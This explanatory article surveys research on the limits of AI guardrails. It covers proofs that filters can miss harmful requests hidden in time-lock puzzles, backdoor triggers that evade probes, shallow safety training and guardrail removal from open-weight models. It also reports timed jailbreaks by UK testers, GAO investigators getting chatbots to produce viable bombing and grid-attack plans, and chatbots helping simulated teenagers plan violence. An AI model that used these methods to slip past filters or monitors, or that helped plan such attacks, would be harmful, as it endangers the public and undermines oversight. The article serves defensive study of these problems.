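The puzzle's maker knows the two prime numbers that multiply to n and can use them to reach the answer in far fewer steps. Cryptographers assume that nobody can find a comparable shortcut without those primes. They haven't proved it, but much everyday encryption relies on similar assumptions.

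Ball and colleagues then construct a model that recovers a disguised puzzle from a request, solves it, and carries out the harmful instruction hidden in it. A filter with much less time than the model cannot solve the puzzle, and they prove that it also cannot distinguish a request containing one from an ordinary request. The filter therefore has to either let the harmful requests through or block innocent ones as well.

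The proof depends entirely on the filter having less time than the model, because a filter with as much time could solve the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues usually express this gap as a power, so that if the model can take t steps, the filter can take only t raised to some power below one, such as the square root of t. With a square root, the filter for a model that takes a trillion steps could take only a million. A filter a tenth the size of its model is weaker, but not obviously that much weaker. However, current models can reason for a long time before they answer, while most filters have to decide quickly, which widens the gap.

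Their theorem on answer filters is stronger because it covers even filters that run for longer than the model, but narrower because it applies only where the harm of an answer is hard to recognise and becomes clear only later. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers. They say an answer filter is trivial to build if the harm is easy to recognise.

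In a product with several layers, a disguised request for a nerve agent might get past the request filter, but a competent answer filter could still stop the reply if it is a recipe in plain English. The two theorems don't rule this out.

### Models built for the proof

Ball and colleagues prove that there are models for which no efficient request filter works. This rules out a filter design that would protect every possible model regardless of what is inside it, but they do not prove that filters must fail for Claude, Gemini or any other particular model. Greg Gluch told Quanta Magazine that the team had started by asking whether developers could align models from outside "without understanding how they work inside", and that the answer was a resounding no. That answer is right as a claim about all possible models, but the magazine went further and reported that the results should hold for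 any filter-based system.

The 2025 paper says that its model "may exhibit contrived behavior", but also that cryptographers have heard this objection before. In 2016, a thief exploited a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million through Ethereum, a system for running financial contracts in software.

Some evidence already supports the comparison. In October 2025, a team led by Jaiden Fairoze exploited the same gap with a method much simpler than a time-lock puzzle. They got forbidden answers from the versions of Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat then on the market, without needing a specially built model.

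In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball and colleagues also tested two small filters from 2024. Of 1,097 known workarounds, 34% got past Meta's Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past Google's ShieldGemma. When the researchers made the requests take more computation to read, the figure for Llama Guard rose to between 66% and 88%. These filters are old and small, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest filters of 2026 would perform, but they show that the gap can matter in practice.

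Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, but their theorem doesn't prove this. It covers only some models, and it doesn't show that equal computation would be enough. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that computational limits of this kind don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

### Looking inside the model

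The theorem on request filters assumes that the filter has no access to the model's weights while it is running, but a developer doesn't have to impose that limit. OpenAI already monitors its model's internal activity in higher-risk uses. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the model has to solve the puzzle and recover the harmful instruction, so a probe (a small program that reads the model's internal activity) might detect the instruction at that point without having to solve the puzzle again.

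*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) supports this in a related setting. A tester who uses a probe to look inside the model does not face the barrier that an outside tester does, and the results depend instead on the probe's accuracy. The paper measures this accuracy by adding the share of harmful cases that the probe catches to the share of harmless ones that it clears, then subtracting one. A probe that catches 90% and clears 95% scores 0.85, while one that guesses at random scores zero.

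Access to a model's internals does not guarantee that misbehavior will be detected either. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers models that misbehave only in response to a trigger whose pattern looks random to anyone without a secret key. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can predict which requests will trigger the misbehavior. The paper argues that probes, which monitor a model's internal activity, face the same difficulty because an efficient program computes that activity from the request. This argument is not conclusive, since a model that responds to a trigger has to compute something that depends on it, and a probe might find that computation.

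### Proofs in the defender's favour

Defenders can also rewrite requests before the model receives them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on this approach in *The Defense Trilemma*. The limit applies to a rewriting program that leaves safe requests unchanged and rewrites similar requests in similar ways. If a series of tiny changes turns a safe request into an unsafe one, the program leaves every safe request in the series unchanged. Because it can't make sudden jumps, it must also leave the request exactly on the borderline unchanged.

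A borderline request may do little harm. To show that clearly unsafe requests also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further condition on how steeply the danger rises. They say their results don't rule out safety training, changes to the model's design, or defences that give up some usefulness. The main theorem also doesn't cover filters that refuse outright, because they make the kind of sudden jump it excludes.

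Other researchers have proved guarantees for particular defences. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses smoothing, a family of methods that make several altered copies of a request and combine the results. The alterations are meant to break workarounds that depend on exact wording. The method needs no access to the weights, so a business can use it with somebody else's hosted model.

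A guarantee like this holds only if its assumptions about the attack are true. Suppose a defence makes 11 altered copies and goes by the majority. If an attack has a one in five chance of surviving in each copy, independently of the others, it wins the majority only about 1% of the time. But if that chance is four in five, it wins about 99% of the time, so voting works less well than using a single altered copy.

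*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested the assumptions behind several defences that check or alter requests, and found that they do not hold for attacks that work through meaning. One defence was a monitor that tracks how suspicious a conversation becomes. Its guarantee assumes that suspicion rises, on average, once an attack begins. In the successful attacks the paper examined, suspicion often did not rise, and even the most favourable version of the monitor raised the alarm in only 12% of them.

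*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) has a more general positive result about combining a model with a filter. Under its definitions, two components that are each secure in their own way can form a secure system together. This gives some mathematical support for using several layers, but the developer still has to establish that each layer is secure, which is the hard part for large language models.

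### From existence to discovery

The negative theorems mainly show that requests that get round guardrails exist, and they leave open how long an attacker would need to find one. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10²⁸² different 60-word requests. Some of these may work, but the theorems don't identify which ones.

Wolf and colleagues come closest to closing this gap. Under an extra assumption, they prove that most texts generated by the model's ill-behaved part would work if they were long enough, so an attacker doesn't have to find one particular text. But an outsider who can only send messages to a hosted model can't generate text from that part alone. The test on Llama 2 used a substitute for it, built with access to the model's weights. Ball and colleagues' harmful requests are easy to produce, but only for a model built to obey them.

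Vassilev notes that the Gödel-style proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that gets past the rules either, and that adding new rules still helps because a prompt that beat the old ones may fail against them. NIST's phrase "just a matter of finding it" leaves out how hard such a prompt is to find, which determines whether a guardrail is useful.

Proving that a workaround exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Someone who intercepts a bank's encrypted message, for example, knows that a key exists, but that knowledge is of little use because finding the key would take too long. Cryptographers can set a minimum for the attacker's work by assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. None of the impossibility theorems gives a minimum for finding a workaround to a real chatbot's guardrails, so researchers have to measure the difficulty by timing skilled people as they try.

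## Laboratory studies of what safety training changes

The proofs about a model's good and bad parts assume that safety training makes unwanted behaviour rarer without removing it. Researchers who have a model's weights can test this by comparing the model before and after safety training and by trying to bring the old behaviour back. Most of these experiments used small open-weight models, and the best known date from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are out of date. Later studies have confirmed some of the findings and corrected others.

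### Abuse from harmless openings

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured how easily base models produce abusive text. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from English web pages, cut each one in half, and had the models continue the first half 25 times, for up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) each time. An automatic scorer, Perspective API, then estimated how likely each continuation was to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. The researchers counted any continuation scoring at least 0.5 as toxic.

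About 77,000 of the openings were harmless. GPT-3 still wrote something toxic at least once in 25 tries for half of them, and the figures for the other models ranged from 44% to 60%. Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways to make GPT-2's output less toxic.

| Change to GPT-2 | Toxic at least once, harmless openings | Toxic at least once, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| Ban on a list of offensive words | 43% | 81% |
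| Extra pretraining on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% |
| Extra pretraining on toxic text | 77% | 96% |
| Steering with a toxicity classifier | 17% | 49% |

Steering looks best, but the researchers sampled only 10 continuations per opening for it, because each took 14 seconds instead of 0.2.

Extra pretraining on clean text lowered the average risk a good deal, but the risk was very uneven and the worst cases remained. For 327 openings, every model, including the cleaned-up versions of GPT-2, produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, while others were innocent but stopped at an opening quotation mark or partway through a phrase such as "full of". For harmless openings, the extra pretraining cut the chance of abuse within 25 tries from 48% to 23%. If all harmless openings carried the same risk, that would mean a fall from about 2.6%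 to about 1% per try, and the number of tries needed for an even chance of abuse would rise from 27 to 67.

The scorer tends to overrate text that mentions minorities, and its scores for 100 machine-written passages correlated only moderately (0.65) with the researchers' own judgements. These clean-up methods also came before the safety training that made ChatGPT possible, so studies of them can't show what that training does.

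### What stays in the weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined the internal workings of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 355 million weights. They trained it on pairs of texts, one toxic and one harmless, using direct preference optimisation, a common form of safety training. This method makes the harmless text more probable relative to the toxic one and penalises large departures from the model's original behaviour.

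Each of the model's 24 layers contains 4,096 stored patterns, and each pattern makes some words more likely and others less so. Part of every layer's output is a weighted sum of these patterns:

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

The patterns (v) are part of the model's weights, while the strengths (m) depend on the text so far. Lee and colleagues found patterns that made swear words and insults more likely, and checked what the training did to them.

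After safety training, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 of the most provocative openings from RealToxicityPrompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic patterns in the model had hardly changed. Every part of the model scored above 0.99 against its original version, on a scale where 1 means that two sets of numbers point in exactly the same direction. The toxic patterns were activated less strongly because many tiny changes in earlier layers kept the model out of the states that trigger them. A small edit to the weights, without any new training, then raised the toxicity score to 0.458, slightly above its original level. The model's general command of language was unaffected.

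The edit is better evidence that the insults remained in the model than the similarity of the weights is. Tiny changes to the weights had halved the toxicity, so two models with nearly the same weights can behave quite differently. But the edit contained no insults for the model to learn, so they must already have been there.

A test on newer models contradicted part of this explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Toxicity again fell by about half or more, and the weights again barely changed. They then took each model as it was before this training and turned down only its 256 most toxic patterns, to the level they had after training. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement, and only about 3% in Llama. The rest came from small shifts throughout the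 network. After training, a little over half the patterns pushed the model away from toxicity and the others pushed it towards toxicity, with a modest net reduction.

So safety training did more than weaken a few bad patterns, but it didn't erase them. Both studies were about toxicity, which is a behaviour, so they don't show whether a model also keeps dangerous knowledge after safety training.

### A refusal that begins and ends early

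Safety training can also be shallow in that it mainly affects the first few words of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Starting a base model's answer with a refusal prevented most harmful answers. The base version of Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The base models had already learned from internet text how refusals continue, so safety training could make a model look safe just by teaching it to open with one.

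To see whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues compared the finished and base models at each position in a harmful answer. They measured the gap between the two models' predictions for the next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(token) × log [p(token) / q(token)],

where p is the finished model's probability, q is the base model's, and the sum covers every possible token. D is zero if the models agree. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

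A model can score well on safety tests in spite of this, because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

If training makes the first factor a million times smaller, the whole answer becomes a million times rarer, even if the second factor stays the same. But this protection disappears if something gets the model past the first token. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the finished Llama model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and when given 40 tokens, it did so 57.0% of the time.

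Qi and colleagues then tried to remedy this by training Llama further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training cases, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

| Test on Llama-2-7B | Attack success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already harmful for 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
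| Answer already harmful for 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated attack, two sets of requests | 36.5% and 65.6% | 18.4% and 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling, two sets of requests | 54.9% and 84.3% | 11.3% and 1.0% |

The model lost little usefulness. Judges preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 51.8% of the time before the remedy and 49.5% after. The remedy worked best on the weakness it was designed for. The automated attack still succeeded on nearly one request in five, and further training on harmful examples could undo the refusals.

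The results suggest that some of the weakness came from the training examples, which developers can change. Safety training examples rarely start with a harmful answer, such as instructions for making a bomb, and then switch to a refusal, so the model had little or no practice at stopping partway. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason, which is that the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun, so training has little left to correct later in the answer. They also find that an answer can turn harmful long after it begins as a refusal, so a model needs to be able to recover at any point.

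Papers from 2026 still call the safety training of current models shallow, but they often rely on the 2024 experiments. How deep the effect goes depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary preference training with a staged version. Across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where a shallow effect would have faded.

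There is also some evidence that signals inside a model can indicate harm even when the model does not refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signals distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer gets longer. The model may continue a harmful answer anyway, but a developer who monitors the signals can stop it.

Another weakness, Wei and colleagues suggested in 2023, is that safety training generalises less widely than a model's abilities, so a model can understand kinds of request that its safety training never covered. More training in stopping partway through a harmful answer would not necessarily fix this.

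### Drift back towards pretraining

Pretraining uses vastly more text than safety training. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that this makes safety training easy to undo, and compare a model to springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the chain, the softer spring stretches further. In their theory, the amount of training text plays the part of stiffness:

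F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔDᵢ

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of one collection of training text, ΔDᵢ is how far the model moves away from it, and F is the pull of the new training, which is the same for every collection. If a model learned from ten trillion tokens of web text and ten million tokens of safety examples, a small amount of new training would damage its fit to the safety examples roughly a million times faster than its fit to the web text.

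The theorem assumes that the model learns from all the text at once, whereas developers train models in stages. It also assumes a particular statistical pattern in the text, an assumption Ji and colleagues call their main theoretical limitation. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem.

Researchers saved versions of a model at successive points in its later training, then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a smaller training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions used different texts, one of which may simply have been easier to predict.

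In a second, more convincing experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen more safe answers behaved better at first but deteriorated faster. The decline then slowed as they approached their original behaviour. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones deteriorated faster, as did versions of another small model with more pretraining. This trend is worrying for developers, but the models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and the researchers did not follow any model through its whole training because of the cost.

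Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same quick return in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. When they instead trained models to misbehave and then trained them on ordinary harmless answers, a few steps of the second training removed most of the bad behaviour.

A small amount of training added late is easy to reverse, whether it taught a model good behaviour or bad. Models' drift back towards abuse therefore doesn't show that internet text has an especially strong influence on them.

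Two more of their results are mildly encouraging. Models trained on varied refusals became safer than models trained on stock phrases, and lost their safety more slowly. When later training had apparently wiped out the effects of safety training, a second round of safety training worked faster than the first, which suggests that some trace had remained. But bad behaviour left a similar trace, and a model that seemed safe could return to behaving badly after a few steps of bad training. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their theory holds at industrial scale. They also trained base models to be safe using a short course of example answers, which is much less safety training than a commercial developer does.

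### Removing guardrails from downloaded models

Finished open-weight models offer a more realistic test, because their developers have done everything they intended to do. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft tried to remove the refusals from 15 such models and found that further training on a single, fairly mild request was enough. The models had 7 to 20 billion weights and came from six families, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

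For gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate on a test covering 44 kinds of forbidden request rose from 13% to 93%. On three other tests it rose from zero to between 91% and 96%, and on a fifth it rose from zero to 46%. Across the 15 models, scores on general ability tests usually stayed within a few per cent of the original models' scores.

Training on one mild request can't teach a model how to answer 44 kinds of forbidden question, so the ability to answer them must have survived safety training. The refusals must also share some mechanism that a little training can disable. This result is the strongest laboratory evidence that safety training suppresses unwanted behaviour without removing it.

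The tests mostly show that a model has stopped refusing to answer, which doesn't mean its answers would work. They also lack a comparison with a model that was never trained on the material. Experiments on filtered training data provide that comparison.

People outside laboratories also remove guardrails. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times article reprinted in The Irish Times, describes how reporters used a free tool to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. The tool's creator told the reporters that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the guardrails from Google's Gemma 4 within 90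 minutes of its release.

Google called the technique a known challenge for all open models. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point says guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models", which would make releasing a dangerous one irreversible. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company doesn't release models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient safeguards. That policy is sensible if users can remove safety training from a model they download, because the decision to release the model then has to depend on what it can do without that training.

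An ability that is easy to restore by retraining might still be very hard to reach by prompting, so these studies don't prove that guardrails fail on hosted products.

Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model, as anyone can with a downloaded copy. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. Even training it to summarise ordinary conversations raised the rate to 23.4%. When they repeated both runs with a rule that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer close to what they had been, the rates were 4.6% and 3.2%. The model learned to summarise almost as well as it had without the rule. A company can enforce such a rule because the training runs on its own computers, but someone retraining a downloaded copy would leave it out.

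### Teaching a model to reason about the rules

In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a different kind of safety training. A capable model receives a request together with the relevant written safety rules, reasons about how they apply, and then answers. An automatic grader discards the poor results. The developer removes the rules from the remaining examples and trains a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so that the model has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

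Deliberative alignment addresses two of the weaknesses above. A model that works out why a request is forbidden may handle new kinds of request better than one that has learned to say "I cannot", and its decision no longer depends on the opening words of its reply. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the method outperformed earlier ones.

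*ShallowDefend* (2026) used a related approach, training a model to assess a conversation before deciding whether to answer. The researchers repeated Qi and colleagues' measurement and found a different pattern. The effect of the training was spread across the whole assessment, peaked around the decision, and then faded. Safety still depends heavily on one decision, but the model now makes it by examining the request.

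Learning to reason about safety did not remove the old behaviour, however. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used seven reasoning models to teach six smaller ones, with up to 14 billion weights. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers, often after sensible-looking reasoning. They were also inconsistent, since many requests that had first produced an unsafe answer produced safe ones more than half the time when the researchers sampled eight answers to each.

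When the trained model gave unsafe answers, its internal activity was closer to that of the model it had started from. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe behaviour comes from the starting model. This fits the covering account, but the starting models had already been trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that the behaviour originated in internet text.

They turned the finding into a safeguard by generating eight answers instead of one and keeping whichever was least like the starting model's. On three collections of attacks, this cut the success rate by an average of 28%, 31% and 35%. It also lowered scores by about 8% on tests of mathematics and about 11% on tests of general knowledge.

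## Timed attacks by expert testers

To estimate how well guardrails hold on hosted products, researchers have skilled people attack the products from outside and time how long they need.

Counting workarounds is an older and cruder method. In October 2024, NIST and the company Humane Intelligence held a two-day exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where about 40 researchers attacked leading AI systems. They found 139 new ways past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. If they worked eight-hour days, they found one for about every four and a half person-hours. Those systems are long out of date, and a count like this gives a trivial slip the same weight as a serious failure.

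### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the best timings. The institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. They count a jailbreak as a success only if it works reliably and produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without guardrails. By the time of the report, the institute had found such a jailbreak for every system it had tested.

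No system met the strictest standard, but the guardrails had become much harder to get round. The institute tried to get help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. This took an expert 10 minutes with the first system and more than seven hours, or roughly 40 times as long, with the second.

The two figures measure different kinds of work. On the first system, the expert found and applied a publicly known weakness, which plenty of users could have done. On the second, the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The improvement is therefore larger than 40-fold for someone who only copies what others post, because that person couldn't break the second system until someone published a method that worked on it.

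Each figure is also the time to one success, and luck plays a large part in any search. Suppose an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of trying. The chance of succeeding within a time t is then

P = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the average time needed. With an average of seven hours, the expert would still have about a one in eight chance of getting through in the first hour. If two systems were equally hard, the chance that the second happened to take at least k times as long as the first would be 1/(1 + k). For 10 minutes against seven hours, k is 42, which gives one in 43. So luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though the true ratio could be a long way from 40.

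A more serious problem is that the institute chose this pair to illustrate progress and doesn't name either system. If different companies made them, some of the gap may reflect how careful each company was rather than progress over time.

The institute attributes the improvement to extra layers of protection, including OpenAI's deliberative alignment and Anthropic's live filters, and to developers finding and patching universal jailbreaks faster. The timings alone don't show whether the better-defended system also refused harmless biology questions more often.

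The testers also had help that ordinary attackers lack. In 2025, OpenAI gave the institute models with no guardrails, prototypes of its safeguards, access to its internal monitoring models and guidance on its safety policies, CyberScoop reported. Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its filters. A tester who can study the defences should find holes faster than an equally skilled outsider, so the times somewhat understate how long the outsider would need. Developers have good reason to give testers this access, since they want to learn about as many holes as they can before anyone else does.

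Xander Davies, in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, described the results as real progress but called time "a pretty rough metric". Davies's team at the institute carries out these attacks, and Davies said it came up with more sophisticated ones every time defenders made progress. If the testers had improved by the time they attacked the second system, seven hours understates how much harder that system was to break. But criminals with enough motivation can improve too, and Davies thought developers were still a long way from solving the problem against dedicated opponents.

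### Ten minutes on any other subject

The seven-hour figure was for one of the most heavily defended subjects. When Davies's team attacked a single model, getting past its guardrails took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Times also varied by company, with the guardrails on some of the latest models at the time lasting about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

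The institute found gaps in the safeguards even within a well-defended subject, and some systems answered certain malicious requests without any workaround. Testers got past the safeguards on open-weight models about as quickly as those on the least protected hosted models.

This is partly because companies choose where to focus their effort. An extra filter for biology does nothing about fraud, and a company may put its best filters on only some of its products. The institute adds that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend. Hardly anyone needs detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous, so a filter can block that whole subject and annoy very few people. Threats and insults are harder to block because novelists, moderators and victims of bullying all have good reasons to discuss them.

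This explains why the public record looks contradictory. A company can publish impressive results for its guardrails on biological weapons on the same day that users post screenshots of vile output from its new model. Davies pointed out that both can be accurate.

Critics claim that users find gaps faster than developers close them. In 2025 that was still a fair description of most subjects, but a poor one of biological misuse on the best-defended systems, where the same team of attackers needed hours instead of minutes. Whether developers could do as well on other subjects depends partly on money and partly on how many harmless requests they are willing to refuse.

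More capable models resisted attacks slightly better than less capable ones, but nowhere near 40 times better. Some researchers had hoped for a larger effect, because a smarter model would understand when somebody was trying to trick it. The institute compared each model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its resistance to attacks from a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.3), meaning that differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the differences in resistance.

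A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its filter doesn't improve with it. The institute gives the example of a model that can follow requests in a language its filter can't process. Ball and colleagues' proof relied on a much more extreme version of this gap between model and filter.

### The adaptation buffer

The institute thinks strong guardrails are worth having even if experts always get through eventually, because they give others time to prepare (the "adaptation buffer").

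It argues that better methods and more efficient computing keep making it cheaper to build a model with any given ability. At first only a few companies can build such a model, so governments can press all of them to guard it well. A few years later far more developers can build an equivalent, and somebody will release one without good guardrails. Nobody can prevent that indefinitely, but strong defences on the most capable and most widely used systems can delay the day when misuse becomes cheap and easy.

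This buffer ends when a workaround spreads and stays unpatched, or when open-weight models catch up, so the seven hours do not measure its length. An expert who breaks a system has not made the ability widely available, and the developer can patch the workaround if the expert reports it. The institute cites outside estimates that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best hosted ones. Defenders can gain some extra time by preparing before the ability arrives, since the buffer starts when they first expect the ability.

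Whether four to eight months is useful depends on the threat. A software company can fix many flaws in that time. Preparing hospitals and vaccine factories for a new kind of biological attack would take much longer.

The institute has some evidence that delaying biological help is worthwhile. In one study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those using leading AI models as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten people succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with a model. Writing a feasible plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out, but the institute also found that beginners could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help.

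The buffer is a weaker reason to guard information that has been public for decades, because defenders have already had that time. The US government's test covered this kind of information.

### Four chatbots in under twelve hours

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, ran its test in spring 2026 and released the results on 18 November. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that its staff chose after discussions with experts, a bomb attack meant to kill many people and an attack on the electricity grid. GAO randomly assigned two of the four most used AI platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) to each scenario. It labelled the platforms A to D in the results, so readers can't tell which platform did what.

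All four produced a plan, each in under 12 hours. The plans included methods and specific targets, and two gave an exact date and time. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got round them each time with common techniques.

GAO then checked whether the plans would work, which few tests of guardrails do. Its staff did research and surveillance, and consulted experts about the parts they could safely verify. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), these experts included the commander of a big-city bomb squad. GAO judged all four plans good enough to carry out.

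GAO's 12 hours and the British institute's seven hours for its second system measure different things, so they don't show that these platforms held out longer. GAO's figure is an upper limit for producing a whole plan, including all the ordinary planning, and the investigators may have spent only a small part of that time on the guardrails. The institute timed the search for a method that would work on many different requests.

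ABC News also reports that GAO ran the test once per platform. If the four platforms are treated as alike, four successes in four tests are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%. Even 40% would be alarming when the request is for a plan to bomb a crowd.

How much skill the test required is harder to judge. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, says the investigators posed as ordinary users, but they were professionals with expert advisers. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. However, the techniques were common, which fits the British finding that protection is much weaker outside biology and suggests that a patient amateur could have done something similar.

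GAO found that the platforms turned existing information into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. A guardrail against this wouldn't stop a disciplined group willing to spend those weeks. It might matter more with somebody who is angry now and, without the platforms' help, would lose interest or talk to somebody before finishing the research.

The test also left out one deterrent. Unlike a GAO investigator, who loses only the account, a real attacker whose account is suspended has to worry that the company has read the conversation and called the police.

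The companies told GAO that they continually test their systems, use several layers of protection, and have all improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Those improvements may have made the plans harder to get, so the 12-hour result applies to the products as they were in spring 2026. Maggie Hassan, the senator who requested the audit, is planning hearings on AI risks for the new Congress in January (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

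### Cheaper tests of everyday harms

Other testers have used far less expertise than either government. In November and December 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings, and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time, while Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses.

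The center defined help broadly. It counted a campus map that ChatGPT offered after a question about school violence, though anyone could find the map on the school's website. These results are therefore much weaker evidence of danger than GAO's plans, but they are stronger evidence of poor judgement, since an adult who heard a child talk like this would not offer a map of the school.

*Online Harms AI Audit* used a more systematic method. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in that audit, had one AI model attack ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in conversations of up to 20 turns, in English and French. The targets came from a Canadian online safety bill and included self-harm, hatred, terrorism, the bullying of children and fake intimate images. A second model marked each reply from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was and from 1 to 5 for how specific:

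score = (convincing + specific − 2) / 8

A refusal scored zero. An attack succeeded if any reply scored at least 0.75, for example with 4 out of 5 on both ratings. Of 420 attacks in May and June 2026, 145 (35%) succeeded.

For three of the products, the researchers tested both the consumer app and the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. An API usually has fewer added guardrails than the app, so comparing the two should give some idea of how much protection the app's extra guardrails add.

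| Product | Attack success rate through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

The comparison between apps and APIs provides only limited evidence about the effect of the apps' extra guardrails. ChatGPT's app resisted attacks much better than its API, but the app mostly served a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so Steel and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guardrails or the different model explained the result. Gemini's app was essentially no more resistant than its API. Claude's two figures represent one and four successful attacks out of 60 each, a difference too small to interpret.

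The gap between companies is much clearer. Through the API, the same attacker succeeded against Gemini and ChatGPT about 37 times in 60, and against Claude once. Claude's protection seems to have come from safety training, because the researchers saw almost no sign of a separate filter blocking the attacks. The model was Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which fits the British finding that resistance depends more on effort than on capability. The result also counts against the idea that only subjects like biology can be defended well.

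But a good score against an automated attacker doesn't guarantee that a product will resist people who keep trying. Claude, one of the products that did best against the automated attacker, was also one of the four platforms that GAO's persistent investigators persuaded to produce an attack plan that spring. The two tests covered different requests and may have used different Claude models.

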